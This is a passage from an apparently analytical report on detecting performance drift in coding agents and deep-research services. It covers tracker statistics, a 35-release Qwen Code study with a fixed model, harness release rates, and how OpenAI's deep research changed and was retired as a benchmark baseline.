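Benchmark scores from different dates are comparable only if the tasks stay the same. On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its BridgeBench test and called this proof of a weakened model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single answer. Nobody had repeated the runs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

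### MarginLab's daily test of the latest release

MarginLab had been testing Claude Code regularly since January. Its page, quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, says the group has no ties to the companies that develop the models. MarginLab tests the coding CLI directly every day, always with the latest release and the newest model. It started the tracker because of Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, which attributed a previous round of complaints to faults in the company's servers.

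At the end of January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant decline in the performance of Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Its pass rate on the tracker's SWE-bench Pro tasks was 54% over the previous month (655 runs), down from a baseline of 58%. The alert drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces.

The tracker runs 50 tasks a day. At a pass rate of 58%, the standard error of a day's result works out to 7.0 points, so chance alone can move the result by about 13.7 points in either direction. A drop from the usual 29 solved tasks to 23 would fall within that range. One commenter saw a threshold of ±14.0% on the tracker's page and called the daily results meaningless.

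The monthly figure is more precise. With 655 runs, the standard error is 1.9 points and the margin is ±3.8, so a four-point drop is just significant. This calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact, but MarginLab must have estimated it from other runs. If it also used 655 runs for the baseline, the margin for the difference would be ±5.4 points, and the drop would not be significant.

However, the formula overstates the error if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, because then only run-to-run variation can make the two periods differ by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would correspond to 1.3 points over 655 runs. The margin for the difference between two such periods would then be ±3.6 points, which makes the drop just significant again. These figures come from other agents and an easier benchmark, so they can't establish whether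 the drop was significant, and the alert is borderline evidence of a real decline.

A commenter also noticed that the chart began on January 8, more than a month after the release of Opus 4.5. If the results from the first days were high by chance, ordinary results would later look like a decline.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a problem in the harness had entered the product on January 26 and that the team had rolled it back on January 28. Shihipar did not estimate the damage.

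The fault probably can't explain the whole decline. At 50 tasks a day, it could have affected at most three days, or 150 of the 655 runs. The pass rate on those days would have had to fall by about 17 points, to roughly 40%, to lower the overall average by four points. A smaller effect combined with bad luck seems more likely. The alert could have gone off without any fault, although its timing makes it look right.

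### The benchmark author's objection

A SWE-bench co-author, posting as ofirpress, objected that the tracker used only 50 tasks and ran them once a day. The co-author would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaged the results. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily attempts would reduce the daily margin of error from 13.7 points to between 1.8 and 2.5.

MarginLab did not use the larger design because of its cost. Its developer said 50 attempts would cost $100 to $150 through the API, and was using a $200 monthly subscription instead. At that API price, the larger design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

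The same co-author suggested that overloaded servers could add to the variation. Several people replied that a tracker should detect declines caused by overload, since customers experience them too. Both positions make sense, because a customer wants to know how well the service works today, whatever the reason, while a researcher who uses Claude Code as a baseline needs to know whether a bad result would recur next week.

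Other readers asked MarginLab to show the Claude Code version beside each result. Because the tracker always installs the latest release, a drop may come from the model, the servers or any recent update to the harness. With version numbers, readers could at least check whether the drop began with a particular release.

### What the tracker could see in April

By spring, MarginLab had moved to Opus 4.6. It published three thresholds for a significant change, which *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists as ±13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 runs and ±2.3 for 1,400. A true decline exactly as large as the threshold would cross it only about half the time, so reliable detection requires a larger decline.

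StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal" on April 6. The lower default effort and the deletion bug were both live that day. The bug should not have affected the tracker, because its tasks don't involve returning to a session after an hour's break. Medium effort could have affected it if MarginLab used the default settings, but Anthropic's own tests had found only a slight loss. The "Nominal" status was therefore compatible with both faults and was not evidence against users' complaints.

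The length limits were even harder to detect. They lasted four days, long enough for about 200 attempts, which gives a margin of error of nearly seven points. If the limits lowered the pass rate by three points, the tracker would need about 2,100 attempts, or six weeks at 50 a day, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, even with an exactly known baseline. Anthropic found its 3% drop by running the same evaluation with and without the instruction. Outsiders could not easily do the same because Anthropic controls the product's system prompt.

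Frequent checking raises the risk of false alarms. If a tracker tests each day's result at the 5 percent level, chance alone will cause at least one false alarm in about 79 percent of 30-day periods.

One way to handle small, lasting changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* (2026) describes a tracker that uses it to separate a sustained decline from ordinary variation. In its usual form, the method keeps a running total:

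new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + baseline − today's score − allowance)

The allowance stops small deviations from building up, and the tracker raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. With a baseline of 58%, an allowance of two points and a limit of 28 points (four times the standard error of a 50-task day), a fall in the true pass rate to 54% would add an average of two points a day to the total, which would typically reach the limit after about two weeks. A fault that lasted only from January 26 to 28 would have to be severe to trigger the alarm.

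### LiveNerf's pinned client

NinjaHawk developed LiveNerf to test whether models get worse after their release, as users often suspect (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). LiveNerf pins the version of Claude Code and keeps the prompts, grading and harness settings the same, so that a change in the results is more likely to come from Anthropic's servers.

The project began on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after the launch of Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. A small decline would hardly change those answers, so these questions were useless for detecting one. The final panel has 78 questions that the model gets right only some of the time, plus 12 control questions. Claude Code answers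 all 90 every day.

| Period | Accuracy | Change from the first ten days, ± standard error | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11 to 20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21 to 30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change is significant. NinjaHawk estimates that the smallest change LiveNerf can reliably detect in a ten-day period is about 6.6 points, and concludes only that no sustained change of that size occurred on this panel.

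Repeating the same questions made the test more sensitive. If Claude Code answers each question once a day, a ten-day period contains 780 answers. The difference between two separate samples of that size would have a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for LiveNerf. At the conventional 5 percent significance level, LiveNerf could detect a change of about 5.0 points 80 percent of the time. NinjaHawk chose a stricter confidence threshold of 99 percent in advance, which reduces false alarms but lets larger changes go unnoticed.

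A 6.6-point change also means something different on this panel than on an ordinary benchmark. NinjaHawk chose the panel's 78 questions from a pool of 2,336 because the model's answers to them were unstable. If only those 78 questions were affected, a 6.6-point drop on them would lower the score on the full pool by about 0.2 points.

One drawback of this selection is that a model may give varying answers to a question because the question is bad. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 candidate questions, eight seemed to have the wrong official answer and about 30 were ambiguous. If the official answer is wrong, a weaker model could score higher. NinjaHawk recorded these problems but left the panel unchanged, because replacing questions midway would have made earlier and later results impossible to compare.

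### Reasoning effort shows up in token counts

A tracker that finds no drift may not be sensitive enough. NinjaHawk tested this by making deliberate changes and checking whether LiveNerf could detect them.

| Deliberate change | Accuracy, ± standard error | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
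| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

None of the drops in accuracy is significant even at the 5 percent level, although one of the tests cut the output by more than half. The fall in tokens is much clearer. The median in the daily measurements stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, whereas a switch to medium effort like the one in March would have lowered it to about 435. LiveNerf therefore provides fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not quietly make such a change to Opus 5.5 during those weeks.

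Token counts are less useful for finding the cause. Replacing the model with its predecessor reduced them by about as much as lowering the effort did, so a drop of a quarter could come from either change. An instruction to write shorter answers would reduce them too. The deletion bug might not have reduced them, and could have increased them if the model had to work out the same things again. A sudden change in token use is a sign that something is different, and researchers should look for the reason before they continue.

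The test with Opus 5 also limits what the accuracy results can rule out. LiveNerf's daily periods contain more answers than this test, but NinjaHawk has not shown that they contain enough to detect a swap between two such similar models. The panel also leaves out coding tasks and long conversations, where much of the harm from Claude Code's spring problems occurred.

### Running the latest release or a pinned one

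MarginLab measures the product that customers get, so its results reflect every harness update, server change and new default. A buyer can use them to check whether Claude Code is as good as it was last month, but not to find out which part changed.

LiveNerf keeps the client version fixed, so it is better suited to finding changes in the model or on the servers, such as the server faults of 2025. A test using a client version from before March 4 would probably have missed all three problems in the April postmortem, because that client would never have received the updates that caused them. Steady LiveNerf results are therefore not evidence that the current release of Claude Code is as good as the pinned one.

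Running both designs side by side on the same tasks would separate the two kinds of drift. If both start from the same release, then:

change in the latest release's score = change in the pinned release's score + final gap between the latest and the pinned release

In an invented example, a pinned release and the latest release both score 58% in January. By March, the pinned release scores 57% and the latest scores 53%. Server changes account for one of the five points the product lost, and harness updates account for the other four. Testing both releases at least doubles the cost.

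A study with a commercial baseline can use a simpler version of the same idea. If researchers alternate runs of the product and their own agent over the same days, with the same model, a server problem will tend to affect both. If they test the product in March and their own agent in May, anything that changed in between could affect the comparison. Alternating does not protect against a fault in the product's harness, so researchers would still need to record the release and could rerun a sample of tasks on a later one.

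A pinned release is also usable only for a limited time, because the vendor can stop offering its model or change the service it connects to. To measure the effect of harness updates alone, researchers need to run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

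## Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code with the model held fixed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding CLI, with the same open-weight model running on their own server. Because the model never changed, lasting differences between releases had to come from the harness. Users who see a coding agent get worse after an update usually blame the model, and nobody had tested that assumption across a long series of releases.

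### How often coding CLIs change

The researchers first counted the releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. The averages ranged from 1.5 releases a week for OpenHands CLI to 18 for OpenCode. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, an older and much larger project, averaged 0.8.

These counts include test builds. Only about 44 of Qwen Code's 288 releases in 201 days were ordinary ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) counted only stable releases, up to late August 2026, and included Claude Code. The last column of the table divides the paper's totals by the number of weeks each product had existed.

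| Product | All releases per week, March 2025 to February 2026 | Stable releases to August 2026 | Stable releases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 930 | about 15 |
| Codex CLI | 12.4 | 175 | about 2.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 192 | about 3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 120 | about 2 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | Not studied | |
| Claude Code | Not studied | 494 | about 6 |

Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each stable release sent to its main model, and found that 29% of updates changed the instructions or the tool descriptions. A few of those changes were very large. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for looking tools up, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the descriptions a day later, so two research groups that installed Claude Code on consecutive days could have tested quite different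 harnesses.

Even a short experiment can span many releases. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software upgrades, reports runs between April 17 and May 5, 2026 that used Claude Code versions 2.1.113 to 2.1.126 and Codex CLI versions 0.121.0 to 0.128.0. Anthropic withdrew length limits in Claude Code version 2.1.116, so some of the Claude Code runs may have included them and others not.

Publication adds a further delay. The last release Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested was v0.10.3, but Qwen Code had reached v0.19.7 by the time their paper appeared in July 2026 (NewReleases, *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.19.7*).

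### One model, 50 tasks and 3,500 attempts

The experiment covered the stable releases from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, except v0.0.11, in which a bug left the agent with few working tools. Releases before v0.0.10 either could not connect to a local model or lacked the necessary logs.

The model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

The researchers chose 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in proportion to its difficulty levels: 20 that a human engineer should fix within 15 minutes, 25 that should take up to an hour, and 5 that should take one to four hours. Every release attempted every task twice, with ten minutes for each attempt. The 3,500 attempts took several weeks of computing.

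For each release, the researchers measured the pass rate and the average number of tokens and tool calls per task. They looked for a trend using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every release scores higher than the one before, −1 if every release scores lower, and near 0 if the scores don't consistently rise or fall.

### Pass rates stayed flat while token use rose

Pass rates averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%. Version v0.0.14, among the earliest releases tested, had one of the best results. The correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.208 (p = 0.231), so the study found no significant improvement.

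Token use did rise with successive releases (correlation with release order 0.743, p < 0.0001). The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%. The researchers describe this as nearly double in their summary, which overstates it. They also compared each release's token use on a task with that task's average across all releases, so that a few very long tasks could not dominate. By this measure, early releases ran as much as 24.2% below average and late ones up to 19.6% above it, an increase of about 58% from the lowest to the highest.

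The summary makes the same claim about tool calls, but the evidence for it is weaker. The average ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 calls per task and varied widely from release to release. Later releases needed only 18% more exchanges with the model, so tool calls could have doubled only if the model also made more of them per exchange.

The researchers offer two reasons for the extra tokens. The initial request grew by about 8%, because of longer instructions and tool descriptions, and the number of exchanges rose by 18%. Each exchange resends the whole conversation, so the two effects multiply. If the fixed instructions made up most of the text, total use would grow by about 27% (1.08 × 1.18). If the accumulated conversation made up most of it, total use would grow by about 39% (1.18²). Either way, much of the 71% increase remains unexplained, though longer tool results could account for some of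 it.

The token figures come from Qwen Code's own logs, so a change in how it counts tokens might also have affected them. According to NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.8.0*, v0.8.0 dropped a library that estimated token counts and began using the counts reported by the model's server. This cannot explain the whole rise, because the earlier v0.3.0 was already using about 600,000 tokens per task.

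Ben Sghaier and colleagues expect costs to rise in proportion to tokens. Customers of a hosted model would probably see a smaller increase, because vendors discount recently processed text and most of the extra tokens are resent conversation. Failed attempts used an average of 698,000 tokens, compared with 259,000 for successful ones.

### How large an improvement the study could have missed

A flat trend over 50 tasks does not rule out a modest gain. The study's own data give an idea of the uncertainty. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), is half of 12.3%, or 0.0615. For the 100 attempts behind each release's score:

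standard error = √(0.0615 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If all 35 releases had been equally good, chance would typically have spread their scores over about 10 points. They spread over 16, so some releases probably did differ. The researchers go further and attribute the fluctuations to the harness because the first and second runs had similar overall distributions. But that similarity shows only that neither round of runs was better overall, and a single release could still have scored well by luck in both of its runs.

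Scores varied so widely that the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a steady improvement only if it added up to about six points over the 35 releases. The best estimate is a gain of two or three points. The study therefore found that the 35 releases did not produce a large improvement for this model on these tasks.

The ten-minute limit could also have hidden some progress. Later releases took more steps, so they were more likely to run out of time on tasks they might otherwise have finished.

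### Two updates and the code changes behind them

Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced some of the changes in their measurements to specific pull requests, which are sets of code changes that maintainers review and merge. For example, the agent became less efficient in v0.1.5, released a day after v0.1.4.

One pull request in v0.1.5 rewrote the three tools the model uses to search a project's files, adding 834 lines and deleting 776. Another changed how the harness formats tool results before the model receives them. The agent's tool calls per task then rose from 7.3 to 10.6 and its token use from 217,000 to 330,000, but its pass rate stayed at 26%. Both changes affected what the model received after a search, so they may have led it to search more, and each extra search made later requests longer.

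The update passed all the project's automated tests. Qwen Code has more than 300, but none runs the agent on a coding benchmark or limits its token use. The maintainers could therefore have released an agent that used far more tokens without noticing.

In the second example, the researchers report that the pass rate fell from 39.4% in v0.4.1 to 32.5% in v0.5.0, and they link the drop to a pull request that changed Qwen Code's message converter. The converter translates between Qwen Code's own message format and the OpenAI-style format that many model servers use. When the model requests a tool, the converter turns the request into a form that the harness can execute, then translates the result back for the model. A mistake in this translation could lose part of a request, and the model would then continue with missing or misleading results.

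The evidence for this link is weak. NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.5.0* describes the change as removing a redundant check and adding tests. The change added 346 lines and deleted eight, so most of it may have been test code that never runs while the agent works. The researchers also mention the removal of "corgi mode", which the release notes describe as obsolete. The rest of the list is mainly translations, notifications and work on an editor extension.

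The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives v0.5.0 a pass rate of 27% and reports its token use as both 561,000 and 450,000 per task. Two complete runs of 50 tasks can only average to a whole percentage, so 39.4% and 32.5% must come from some other count. The token increase in v0.1.5, used as the efficiency example, is 52% in one passage and 139% in a later one.

Chance could also explain the drop. The difference between two releases has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a seven-point change is just significant if a researcher compares only a single pair. Among 34 updates, one or two changes of that size should appear even if no update had any effect. The next release, v0.5.1, had the largest gain in the study, from 27% to 34%. A rebound like this would be expected if v0.5.0's two runs had scored low by chance.

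The researchers suggest two possible causes for that gain. One is a change to the tool descriptions, but NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.5.1-nightly.20251219.d07ae35c* (2025) describes it as a change for compatibility with Google's Gemini, which the experiment did not use. The more plausible cause is a five-line fix that altered the default sampling parameters, which control how the model chooses among possible next words. The researchers had kept Qwen Code's defaults, so the way the model produced text may have changed even though its weights stayed the same in all 35 releases.

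Because Qwen Code is open source, somebody could settle such a question by building v0.5.0 without the converter change and comparing it with the original. Scores on the 50 tasks have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs, so by the usual sample-size formula, four runs of each version would be enough to detect a seven-point effect. That would take 400 attempts, about a ninth of the number in the whole study.

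### Which components carried the most risk

To look beyond single examples, the researchers divided the harness into ten components and measured how the code in each changed from release to release. They then correlated these changes with pass rate, token efficiency and tool-call efficiency. They concluded that changes to the layer that handles communication with the model and to the context-management layer carried the most risk. Changes to security code and to extensions such as plug-ins seemed safest.

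This result makes sense because the two risky layers determine what the model receives. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a similar link in Codex. OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about quality and attributed them to several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour rather than a single large fault. Some of these came from new features such as compaction, a form of context management that shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context.

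The correlations add little support. For the layer that communicates with the model, the only result about pass rate is a correlation of −0.336 with the ratio of added to deleted lines (p = 0.049). It weakens to −0.221 once the researchers account for the overall size of each release, and would then no longer be significant. The ratio also measures whether developers mostly added or mostly removed code, not how much they changed. In the same layer, releases that mostly added code tended to use fewer tokens. For context management, the only finding is that releases that mostly added code there tended to use more tokens (a correlation of −0.346 with efficiency).

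Many such correlations would arise by chance. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes give 270 combinations, which the researchers examined twice, once for each release as a whole and once for the change since the previous release. If no real effects existed and every test were possible, each set of 270 tests would produce about 13 false positives at the 5 percent level. The researchers report five significant results in the first set and six in the second. They describe their p-values as corrected for multiple testing, but the printed values for components match uncorrected ones, and none of the 11 results would remain significant after correction across 270 tests.

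In one table, they also interpret a positive correlation as lower token use for the layer that communicates with the model but as higher token use for the user interface.

A separate analysis of 22 features of each release shows why the correlations don't establish causes. Releases in which more of the changed code came from new features had higher pass rates (correlation 0.438). The ratio of bug reports to feature requests was even more strongly correlated with pass rate (0.546), but there is no obvious reason why more bug reports would improve an agent. Popular or mature releases may attract more of them. When the researchers compared each release with the one before, which removes most slow trends of this kind, none of the 22 features was significantly related to the change in pass rate.

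### From Qwen Code to closed products

The rise in token use and the flat pass rate are the study's best-supported results, but they come from one harness with one fairly weak model. Liu and Han ran a small Qwen model whose pass rate was more than twice as high. A stronger model might ignore clumsy instructions that confuse a weaker one, or make better use of new tools.

Fixing the model creates a further problem, because vendors adjust their harnesses as they release new models. Qwen, the Alibaba group behind the software, says that Qwen Code and its Qwen3-Coder model "ship and evolve together". The experiment used Qwen3-Next, a different model from the same company, so an update that helped Qwen3-Coder or a later model could have had no effect on its performance, or worsened it. Ordinary users who adopted each new model with each new harness may have seen the product improve considerably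 over the same months.

Paixão and colleagues found evidence of such adjustments in the four open-source harnesses they studied. Developers gave a reason for 444 changes to the text or tools that the model receives, and 150 of those changes were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour. An instruction written to correct one model's habit may be useless for its successor.

An outsider cannot repeat the Qwen Code experiment on Claude Code with Anthropic's models, because those models run only on hosted endpoints. Running old Claude Code releases with an open-weight model would keep the model fixed but test a pairing Anthropic did not design.

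The intercepted requests at least show that closed harnesses change in similar ways. Between the first and latest releases that Paixão and colleagues captured, the first request grew 2.3-fold in Claude Code, 4.5-fold in Qwen Code and 7.8-fold in Codex, but shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode. They did not run any tasks, so the longer requests don't prove that the agents got worse. Much of Qwen Code's growth came after the releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested. Version 0.21.2 alone added 65,282 characters of tool descriptions.

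### A product name without a version

Suppose a research group reports that its own agent, using the same Qwen3-Next model, solves 33% of these 50 tasks and beats "Qwen Code". That agent would lead the weakest release in the study by ten percentage points but trail v0.0.14 by six. Part of that range is luck, but readers would still need to know which release the group tested to interpret the comparison. A claim about efficiency would be even harder to interpret, because average token use differed about threefold between v0.1.4 and the latest releases.

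An experiment's date does little to identify the version used. Claude Code has about six stable releases a week, so a paper that reports running it "in March" could have used any of more than 25 versions. Reporting a range of versions, as *SWE-Chain* does, is more useful, but readers also need to know which version produced each result.

Recording the exact version takes almost no effort, and it usually lets others install the same harness later. OpenAI lists Codex CLI versions with the command that installs each one. Paixão and colleagues tried to run 1,911 old releases of five products and got 1,886 of them, or 98.7%, to send a first request. They recommend that researchers report the release, the model's settings, any project-specific instructions and the enabled features, and that they save the captured request where possible. Readers could then see what was sent to the model even after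 the vendor had withdrawn it.

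## OpenAI's deep research as a baseline that was replaced

OpenAI's deep research runs on the company's servers and has no public version number, so researchers can't reinstall an old release as they usually can with a coding CLI. A study can identify the version it tested only by the date, the access route (ChatGPT or the API) and, when OpenAI discloses it, the model. OpenAI has replaced the original models in ChatGPT and shut down the API versions, so scores published for "OpenAI Deep Research" come from several different systems.

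### From o3 to "the latest models"

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a service that works for 5 to 30 minutes per question and runs on a version of o3 optimised for web browsing and data analysis. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) calls this an early version of o3. The o3 model that developers could later call has the date April 16 in its name, so a researcher who runs it in another harness is not using the launch model.

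On April 24, 2025, OpenAI added a lighter, cheaper version of deep research based on o4-mini. ChatGPT switched to it automatically once a user reached the monthly limit for the full version. OpenAI then released two models for developers, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, both with snapshots dated June 26, 2025. *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* presented them as the same models that ChatGPT used. In July, OpenAI also offered deeper research with a visual browser through ChatGPT's agent mode, and kept the original service available.

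The largest change came on February 10, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that day describe a research plan that users can edit, searches limited to chosen websites and a new report view, but don't name the model. An announcement on X did, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that the service moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2. A "legacy" mode stayed available for a few weeks. On March 19, OpenAI announced that it would remove that mode on March 26.

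The API models lasted longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists their retirement as announced on April 22, 2026, with a shutdown date of July 23, about 13 months after the snapshot date.

| From | Deep research in ChatGPT | Deep-research models in OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | A version of o3 | None |
| April 24, 2025 | A version of o3, then one of o4-mini after the limit | None |
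| June 26, 2025 | As before | o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2, plus a legacy mode | As before |
| March 26, 2026 | The current mode only | As before |
| July 23, 2026 | The current mode only | None |

Since then the product has become harder to identify. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* described it only as running on "the latest models". OpenAI added GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 to ChatGPT during the year, and the page does not list which of them deep research used, or when. Users can still choose a "legacy model" for a task, but they probably cannot get the original service that way, because OpenAI retired o4-mini from ChatGPT in February and scheduled o3's removal for August 26.

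OpenAI may also change settings without changing the model. On January 10, 2026, it lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ordinary chats. It also lowered the "Extended" level by mistake and restored it on February 4. The company says it adjusts default thinking times periodically. OpenAI's note on the change does not concern deep research, but a similar change there would be just as hard for outsiders to detect.

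Even a vendor's changelog can change. A copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* from September 10, 2026 has a September 9 entry that introduces deep research in two more parts of the product, ChatGPT Work and Codex. A copy from the end of October still has other entries for September 9 but not this one. Researchers who rely on a vendor's changelog to date their baseline should save a copy of it.

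### Microsoft's separate dates

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and retires them on its own schedule. *o3-deep-research*, a page of an independent tracker of Azure models, lists the model as deprecated on June 26, 2026 and retired on December 26, 2026. According to those dates, Azure customers could keep calling o3-deep-research for five months after OpenAI had shut it down.

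The Azure version differs from the old service. Microsoft's *Introducing Deep Research in Azure AI Foundry Agent Service* describes a research model grounded with Bing Search, so its reports depend on Microsoft's search engine and harness as well as OpenAI's model. Microsoft's consumer app, Copilot, had a feature also called Deep Research, separate from both products. That feature's retirement takes effect after August 18, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*.

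### Which product a published score refers to

Du, Xu and colleagues published DeepResearch Bench in June 2025. It ranks agents, including OpenAI's service, on 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The paper came out about two weeks before the date of the API snapshots, so the first OpenAI reports it evaluated must have come from ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's query limits matter for a benchmark of this size. At launch, a Pro subscriber had up to 100 queries a month, enough to attempt each task only once. From April 24, 2025, the monthly allowance was 250 queries for Pro, 25 for Plus and 5 for free accounts. A single Plus account would have needed four months to run every task once, and OpenAI could have changed the service during that time.

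After April 24, a report could come from either the o3 version or the lighter o4-mini version, depending on how many queries the account had already used that month. A team that did not check could have averaged scores from both versions and published the result as one product's score.

Someone who copies a score from June 2025 into a paper written in 2026 is comparing a new agent with a service that no longer exists. The comparison can still show progress since 2025, but not that the new agent beats ChatGPT's current deep research.

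DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity, appeared in February 2026, the same month OpenAI moved deep research to GPT-5.2. A score for "OpenAI Deep Research" from around that time could belong to the o3 version in ChatGPT, the GPT-5.2 version or either API model. The publication date alone isn't enough to tell which, so readers also need to know the model, whether it was accessed through ChatGPT or the API, and the day the reports were collected.

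### API models as stand-ins

Collecting 100 reports by hand in ChatGPT is slow, so researchers often test a model through OpenAI's API instead. How well that model represents the product depends on which one they choose.

DeepResearchGym, a 2025 benchmark built around a stored copy of the web, tested Perplexity's Sonar and a search preview of GPT-4o, which was a chat model with web search. OpenAI treats search and deep research as different products. Search quickly returns a short summary, while deep research reads and analyses many sources before it writes a report. Beating the preview is therefore a much lower bar than beating deep research.

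Nobody can repeat that half of the comparison through OpenAI's standard API, because OpenAI shut down gpt-4o-search-preview on July 23, 2026, together with the deep-research models. The shutdown does not affect Sonar, which Perplexity runs. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra as a substitute for the preview. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer objected to an earlier suggestion, GPT-5.4 mini, and argued that gpt-5-search-api was the proper successor. OpenAI's web search guide lists gpt-5-search-api as the model for search through that older interface, which supports the developer's argument.

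The two deep-research models were much closer to the product, but researchers still had to make choices that ChatGPT handled automatically. OpenAI's *Deep research* required developers to supply at least one data source, such as web search or a collection of files, but made a tool for running code optional. The launch version in ChatGPT could run Python, so a researcher who left out the code tool would have tested a weaker agent under the same name.

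One developer in nikunj's thread used a million tokens with o3-deep-research and received no report because the limit on output tokens was too low. If a benchmark script had counted this run as a failure, it would have lowered the agent's score for a mistake in the wrapper.

Price may also have influenced the choice of baseline. The o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and o4-mini cost a fifth of that. Another developer in the thread used about a million input tokens and a million output tokens on each of three questions, or roughly $50 per question at o3's prices, before search fees. A single pass over 100 such tasks would cost $5,000. The developer was exploring conjectures, and ordinary benchmark tasks may cost less, but a research group might still pick the lighter model to save money. A group that does so should name the model in its results.

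### How long a fixed model stays available

The API models had one advantage over ChatGPT as baselines, because OpenAI offers a dated snapshot of *o4-mini-deep-research* so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". The snapshot fixed the model but not the web pages or how the search tool ranked them, and OpenAI guaranteed the snapshot for only a limited time.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants such as deep-research models. Preview models can get as little as two weeks. The deep-research models got almost exactly three months. Researchers who submitted a paper in April 2026 could have lost their baseline before the reviews came back, leaving them unable to run extra tests that a reviewer asked for.

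The same list of shutdowns covers several models from the coding studies described above. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.2-Codex, which ResearchGym ran in Codex, from the API on July 23. It plans to remove GPT-5, which METR used in both Codex and Triframe, on December 11, 2026, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in both social-science studies, on April 1, 2027. The Codex CLI releases used in those experiments will still be available after the models are removed.

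OpenAI says that after a model is shut down, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for it through the sales team. Few academic groups are likely to do this for one baseline.

### What a researcher can test now

OpenAI's suggested replacement for the deep-research models keeps changing. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol in its list of shutdowns. In August 2026, it recommended that developers use GPT-5.5 at high or xhigh reasoning effort for deep research, and by late November it recommended GPT-6.2 Astra at the same settings. These are general models with a search tool attached, so a researcher who follows the advice is building a new agent.

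That new agent is easier to document than the old service. The search tool can return the URL of every page the model consulted, and a log lists searches, opened pages and searches within a page separately. Researchers can restrict the search to up to 100 domains or block up to 100. They can also turn off live access, so the model can read only pages OpenAI has already stored. Changes to the live web then can't affect a run, but OpenAI still controls what is stored and can update it.

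By default, the tool limits how much text from search results it returns during a run, which could make the baseline too weak. OpenAI recommends lifting the limit for demanding research or evaluation runs that might otherwise stop early. A study that keeps the limit should report that.

Researchers who want the product that people use still have to go through ChatGPT, where they face the same problem as with unattended coding CLIs. The service may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a plan for the user to edit before it begins. A study should decide its answers in advance, for example by accepting every plan unchanged, because helping one agent but not another would make the comparison unfair. Deep research can also automatically use apps connected to the account if the account's permissions allow it, so a researcher's own files could end up in a baseline report. A new account without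 connected apps avoids this.

### Comparisons run by a vendor

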